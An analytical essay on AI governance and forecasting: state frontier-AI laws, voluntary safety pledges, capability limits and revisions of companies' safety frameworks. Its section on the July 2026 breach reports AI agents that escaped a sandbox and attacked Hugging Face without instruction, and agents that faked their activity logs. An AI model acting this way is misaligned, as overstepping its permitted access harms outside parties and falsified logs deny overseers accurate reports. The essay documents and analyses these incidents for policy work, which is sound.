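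The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The case shows how hard it is to enforce a company's duty to follow a document it wrote itself. The company can defend itself by pointing to vague wording, and the law gives it little reason to write more precisely.

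Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and none had become public by early December 2026. His department expected to need eight staff, about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to a 2025 fiscal analysis by the California Legislature. Cal OES is far larger, with $3 billion and 1,914 positions in its proposed budget (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). But $2.4 billion of that is for special programmes and grants, such as disaster funding, and we can infer almost nothing from these figures about how many people read AI reports. As late as November, Ziosi wrote of California as still having to make basic choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information.

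States have used older, broader laws instead of fining anyone under SB 53. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for deceptive marketing on 14 October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

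These laws can also cost a company more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum for both defendants together would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). But a court could instead count one violation for each person OpenAI misled. If that were 100,000 people, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

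Private groups can use the unfair competition law too. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Forecasters asking whether California will "enforce its AI law" therefore need to specify whether a suit under another statute counts.

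### The July 2026 breach as a test of reporting duties

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its agents, which had escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI hadn't told the agents to attack anyone outside that environment.

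Only one of the three state frontier laws, California's SB 53, was in force. At a hearing in August, a senior Cal OES official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the local news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

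Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind requires no harm, but three conditions must hold at once:

- The model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring.
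- This happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law's exclusion covers tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The evidence of deception has also grown since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. Mission Local cites a later finding by the evaluator METR that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited damage. The state's reading is defensible, but a court might disagree with it.

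| Duty | In force in July 2026? | Did the breach trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident reports | Yes | No, according to Cal OES |
| New York and Illinois, incident reports | No | No; their definition is identical to California's |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Yes, but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines | Arguably |
| General data-breach laws in California and the EU | Yes | Possibly, for Hugging Face, if the data were personal |

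The EU act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm, but the code of practice that OpenAI signed covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and requires a first report within five days. One of the models was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't apply to that model.

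Because New York and Illinois share California's definition, their laws will barely raise the chance that a state learns of the next incident. A low number in the first Cal OES summary won't prove that companies are hiding reports. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents, but if the largest one wasn't reportable, most of the others probably weren't either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

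The definition of a reportable incident could change. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and testing. A forecast of how many incidents companies will report in 2028 therefore depends on possible amendments as well as on how their models behave.

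### A checklist for the stated date

1. Find the current text and date in the official record, and start from 50% for a law with a wait of more than a year or 90% for one with a wait of six months or less.
2. Count the legislative sessions before the date. With none left, postponement is very unlikely.
3. Read what the governor and sponsors said at the signing. A promise to revise the law should lower the estimate sharply.
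4. Check whether companies need something that doesn't exist yet, such as agency rules, technical standards or qualified auditors.
5. Look for a federal bill that would displace the duty before it begins.
6. Ask who would sue, on what grounds and in which court.
7. Estimate enforcement separately, from the number of staff, who may bring a case and how the law defines a violation.

Illinois's audit duty, which begins on 1 January 2028, is a useful example. Its wait of almost 18 months suggests 50%, but Governor Pritzker supported the law without Polis's kind of reservations, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. On the other hand, legislators will meet in 2027, national standards for auditors don't exist, and Congress may displace state duties on catastrophic risk. A forecaster might put the chance of postponement at 10%, of repeal or a major amendment at 5%, of displacement by a federal law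 at 10% and of a court order at 4%. If each figure assumes that none of the earlier problems has occurred, the chance that the duty binds on time is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.74

or 74%.

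## Which firms will sign a voluntary pledge

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, although no law requires them to. Illinois's audit requirement can't take effect before 2028. Knowing what firms gain by committing themselves helps to forecast which ones will sign the next pledge.

### Acting first to avoid a law

In one economic account, firms act voluntarily when doing so costs them less than the law it helps to avert. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) develops this idea in a model of polluting firms. The firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend time and money pressing for a law. If it does, the public and the firms compete to influence how strict the law will be.

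In a simplified version, let B(r) be the public's benefit from the clean-up a law would bring, B(s) its benefit from the voluntary clean-up, and F the cost of campaigning. People will leave the firms alone if

B(s) ≥ B(r) − F

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost the public $30 million. A voluntary clean-up worth $70 million is then enough to prevent the campaign. The firms meet a weaker standard than the law would have set, and the public is no worse off because it saves the $30 million. Maxwell and colleagues work out when voluntary action leaves everyone at least as well off as the political fight would have.

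If campaigning for a law costs more than $100 million, no one will campaign and the firms don't have to do anything. As campaigning gets cheaper, the firms have to offer more. Once it is nearly free, they would have to offer almost as much as the law demands, and may prefer to risk the legislature passing it. The model therefore predicts that pledges will be most useful when a law is a real threat but campaigning for it is still expensive.

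Maxwell and colleagues also used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases when membership grew. This fits the model, but members may also pressure firms as customers or employees.

Suppose a law would cost a firm K, and signing a pledge lowers the chance of the law from p₀ to p₁. Avoiding the law is then a sufficient reason to sign if the pledge costs less than (p₀ − p₁) × K. For example, if the law would cost $50 million and signing lowers its chance from 30% to 20%, this reason is sufficient if the pledge costs less than $5 million.

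This calculation has two weaknesses. If the pledge prevents a law, firms that didn't sign benefit too, so each firm would rather let others sign. A pledge can also make a law more likely, and if it does (p₁ is higher than p₀), a firm that only wants to avoid regulation should refuse to sign. When President Trump was considering a voluntary review of new models in May 2026, his adviser David Sacks warned him of fears that it would one day become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the executive order on AI that gave Trump cold feet*. The fear is reasonable, since three states now require the safety frameworks that leading developers first published voluntarily.

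Governments may also sponsor pledges because they can't pass anything stronger. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) argues that such agreements can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Firms sign these pledges because signing commits them to little, so their signatures are poor evidence of how much they fear a law.

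### Other reasons to sign

Firms may sign to protect a shared reputation. Nash studied environmental codes at US trade associations and found that the codes emerged only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. In such an industry, one company's accident damages the reputation of the others.

Some firms may sign a pledge because they want government business. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all four later signed the White House accord. But Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell a great deal to the government, have not signed it, so this motive can't fully explain which firms sign.

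Employees can also push a firm towards a pledge. In July 2026, 1,134 people working at OpenAI and other AI companies joined calls for shared safety measures. AI researchers are expensive to replace, so their employers have reason to listen to them.

Legal liability can be a reason to sign or to refuse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, points out that after an accident a firm could cite its membership of a safety programme as evidence that it wasn't negligent. This matters to AI firms. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But if a firm breaks a specific promise, that could help prosecutors accuse it of deceiving customers. A vague pledge reduces this risk and still gives the firm some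 protection against claims of negligence.

A firm may also sign to raise its rivals' costs, just as it may endorse a law that requires what it already does.

A firm's lobbying can help show why it signs pledges, since the signature alone doesn't reveal the motive. Anthropic signs pledges and also supports legislation, so a wish to avoid laws is a poor explanation for its signing.

### Who joined Responsible Care

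In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and when King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled any of them for falling short.

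King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that factories filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program. So were firms that polluted more than their peers.

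The members then improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who studied only its members. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have seemed dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully, which would also have made their later progress look slower.

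The researchers suspect that Responsible Care failed to speed up progress because it had no penalties. They contrast it with the US nuclear power industry's safety programme, which had fewer members, less competition between them and a government regulator that could punish offenders. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced Responsible Care's codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks.

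If AI firms behave similarly, the best-known companies and those with the most embarrassing records will sign first. Before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the White House accord, all three had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. A signature is poor evidence that a firm is unusually careful, though these disclosures don't prove that the three are less safe than other developers, which may have had incidents without disclosing them.

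### The pledges so far

In July 2023 seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Some commitments involved outside oversight, but they didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

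The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to hold back models whose risks exceeded thresholds each company set for itself. Nvidia joined later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act was already law, so signing couldn't prevent regulation, but companies that refused had to find another way to show they complied with the act and could expect more questions from the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter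 and called the copyright rules overreach.

In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a wider voluntary framework for government review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. A forecasting question about whether a firm complied with it would be almost impossible to resolve.

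The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is public and fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

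Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It mentions possible later laws, which left room for different readings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the accord looks more like Lyon's weak substitute than an attempt by firms to prevent an imminent law.

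The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it, but they accepted some in December after meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that, besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. An open-ended pledge can therefore become more demanding after companies have signed it, when pulling out would attract attention.

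The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed the accord on 9 November, before the accord's deadlines. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call, but Google and Meta did not.

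Chinese developers mostly sign domestic commitments. Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about how their systems work. The text resembles the Seoul commitments but is more general.

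### What predicts a signature

The table shows eight American companies and two Chinese ones.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
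| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | No | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | Unconfirmed |

("No" means only that the company didn't sign. It may not have been invited, and xAI had barely launched in July 2023.)

The eight American companies fully signed in 26 of 32 cases across the first four pledges, or 81%. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a large American developer will sign a new pledge, though it is probably a little high because the table excludes pledges that nobody wanted to sign.

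Whether a firm signs seems to depend a lot on who asks. Meta signed both White House pledges but neither the EU code nor the Paris Call. The cautious formula used earlier for state laws, (s + 1) / (n + 2), gives Meta a 25% chance of signing the next pledge from Brussels or Paris. It gives Anthropic, which signed all five pledges, an 86% chance of signing the next one. Both estimates rest on very few cases.

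Companies also watch their rivals, so they are likely to move together. A firm that stays away from a signing ceremony attended by all its competitors has to explain why. If six firms each have a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all six sign may be around 80%, compared with 53% (0.9⁶) if they decided independently. For the same reason, news that two firms have signed should raise the forecast for the others.

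Vague wording makes a pledge easier to sign, but some firms may still decline. Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, though it asked for very little. Deadlines that are months away, as in Seoul, seem to deter few firms from signing. They probably affect whether firms keep a promise more than whether they make it.

Legal consequences may matter more. Five of the eight companies fully signed the EU code, the only one of these pledges tied to an enforceable law. The same companies gave 21 of 24 possible signatures to the three pledges without penalties that came before and after it. But one pledge is weak evidence, and Meta objected partly to what the code required.

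### A pledge to limit capability

All these pledges let companies keep building more capable models if they take certain precautions. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that could require a far greater sacrifice. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reported the plan on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

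OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, which is a reason both to build it and to limit it. It also argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check it or include a penalty for crossing it.

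OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N words is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. (Models actually predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

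Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback.

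凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by training a model to have a higher loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives such tokens a probability of e⁻²⁰ instead of e⁻⁴. Its average loss rises by 16/200, or 0.08, which raises its perplexity by about 8%. It could still do almost everything else as well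 as before.

His third objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He also wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

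OpenAI's case is still reasonable. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't cover later training and is hard to compare across companies, and he proposed using it with other measurements. Larsen and colleagues think a simple version would be good but worse than other ways to slow development. Kaplan has the better argument about using perplexity as the sole limit, but he and Pachocki largely agree that companies need several measures. Each firm has a commercial interest in the choice, because a limit on perplexity would mainly hurt whichever company relies most on the first stage of training.

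Someone would have to check the figures, and competitors can't easily police one another, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties they can agree on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk teams have. If other developers did the same, evaluators could verify a limit without companies having to trust their rivals.

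OpenAI and Anthropic seem more likely to support common limits in principle than to accept a limit that could stop a model. A joint statement in favour of common limits, with no number attached, seems about 50% likely by the end of 2027, because both have endorsed slowing development in some form and the statement would require little of them. The chance that both adopt the same numerical ceiling on capability by then is lower, perhaps 8%. None of the five pledges in the table set a common ceiling of this kind, and the formula used above gives 14% for 0 out of 5. The estimate here is lower because the measure is disputed and there is no agreed checker.

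## How strong a company's safety commitment is, and whether it is kept

Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has also promised that if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks. The second promise could matter far more, but a forecaster should be much more confident that the company will keep the first.

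The difference lies in the wording. A commitment is strong if an observable event triggers it, it names a specific action and a date, someone outside the company can judge the result, and the company can't easily rewrite it. A promise that requires nothing new of the company changes little, but a demanding one gives the company a reason to back out. The table applies these tests to the two promises, both from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

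| Test | Risk report every 3–6 months | Delay when clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar | A highly capable model, and "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have one |
| Action | Publish a report with specified contents | Delay "as needed" |
| Date | Within six months of the last report | None |
| Judge | None named, but anyone can see whether a report appears | Anthropic |
| Cost | Staff time and some awkward disclosures | Possibly months of revenue and the lead itself |
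| Ease of change | The board can approve a new text at any time | The same |

Only Anthropic can decide whether it has a significant lead, and its duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has one. The stronger clause also has a gap, because Anthropic can redact the public version of its report. A report published on time may therefore leave out what readers most need to know.

Companies risk little by being precise about promises that are easy to keep, so precise but undemanding commitments are probably common. People who write forecasting questions may pick the clause that is easiest to resolve and end up forecasting a publication schedule when they wanted to know about dangerous models.

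### How often the texts change

Three developers' frameworks have the longest histories. The dates below come from the companies' own documents, including the version lists from Anthropic and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

| Developer | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0, September 2023 | Tied safeguards to capability levels, with a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| Anthropic | 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
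| Anthropic | 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Added capability thresholds; narrowed a security standard |
| Anthropic | 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| Anthropic | 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research, among smaller changes |
| OpenAI | Beta, December 2023 | Allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower |
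| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Allowed release of "high" capability models with sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0, May 2024 | Set critical capability levels in four areas |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each of them |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation as a risk |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Raised security against misuse; added a section on governance |

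Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in about 38 months, or once every 4.8 months. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one more revision within a year is 1 − e^(−12/4.8), or about 92%. Only two of the eight were new major versions, so on the same assumption the chance of another major version within a year is about 46%. A question about what the policy will require in late 2027 should therefore specify whether it refers to today's text or the text at that time.

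Some revisions followed a missed requirement. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That is a reasonable argument, but a forecaster estimating whether a company will meet a recurring deadline should also account for the chance that the company will extend the deadline. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed a security standard by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

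OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates what a model can do before safeguards, whereas the company's earlier rating measured the risk that remained after them. A model rated "high" today might therefore have counted as "medium" under the old rule. This makes it easy to misread Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high-risk" ones. The revision loosened the commitment in a different way, by letting OpenAI itself decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without a fixed scale for what remains.

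The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions for forecasters, because they can use it to resolve a question.

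The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also made the company's adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest revision an improvement overall, but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

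All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a rival will release a riskier model within a year, and a 50% chance that a company would then relax a particular safeguard, this condition alone lowers the chance that the safeguard stays in place by 15 percentage points.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second series of versions was already softer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that period allowed the company to use interim measures when it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, and a footnote let it lower the requirements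 if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 went further and removed the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

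Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional and could have stated a condition directly if it had meant one.

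In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers with arguments that only Anthropic itself had to find reasonable. But he thought dropping the commitments openly was more honest than quietly breaking them.

Karnofsky reads the text correctly, though the critics are right about what many readers believed. The text matters more for forecasting. A company that can revise a burdensome promise will feel the most pressure to do so shortly before the promise starts to restrict it, so years of apparent compliance are weak evidence that it will keep the promise. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others carried on.

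Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

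Anthropic then slowed down without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic might extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

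Anthropic held back a model after removing its pause promise, so the removal did not mean that it would never do so. But forecasts about the episode are hard to score. Outsiders can't verify that the delay lasted six weeks because they don't know the original schedule. News reports also disagree about what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, while Lotz describes delayed training. The essay also mentions separate pauses in the release of finished models. The answer to whether Anthropic would "delay its next model" could depend on whether it delayed training or release.

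The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A one-day price change can't isolate the effect of the delay, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company.

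Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. The action and its length are specific, but the company decides which models count and calls the rule experimental. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

### Meeting a threshold on the strength of a forecast

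One of the most important triggers in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the pace seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce a gain of 9², or 81-fold. The company also meets the threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

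Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for its stock market listing, warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. A document about its newest model, dated the day before this change, said that Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording and notes that Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Both statements can therefore be true, since the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model.

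METR, an outside evaluator, had already suggested that the judgement was close. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the figures there implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

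Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, a model that could cause dramatic acceleration required security strong enough to resist theft by states. The July 2026 version recommends such security for the industry and doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its search for ways around its safeguards.

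Anthropic must also have an outsider review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which is one the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has treated the threshold as met based on expectations, without saying that any current model crosses it, so outsiders can't be sure whether this duty already applies. The next risk report, due by February 2027, should make this clear. A reasonable forecast is an 85% chance that it comes with a published outside review, since METR reviewed part of the August report anyway.

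### Scoring companies from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It uses a scoring rubric to grade 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was just over 50%. The top six companies all belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%.

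The firms did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. A low score for weight security is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than a low score for, for example, publishing reports on what a model can do. The researchers mainly criticised the commitments themselves, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

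The Seoul commitments had a clearer test, because signatories had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and two joined later. METR compiled the list after the deadline, so at most 10 of the original 16, or about 63%, were on time by METR's definition. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

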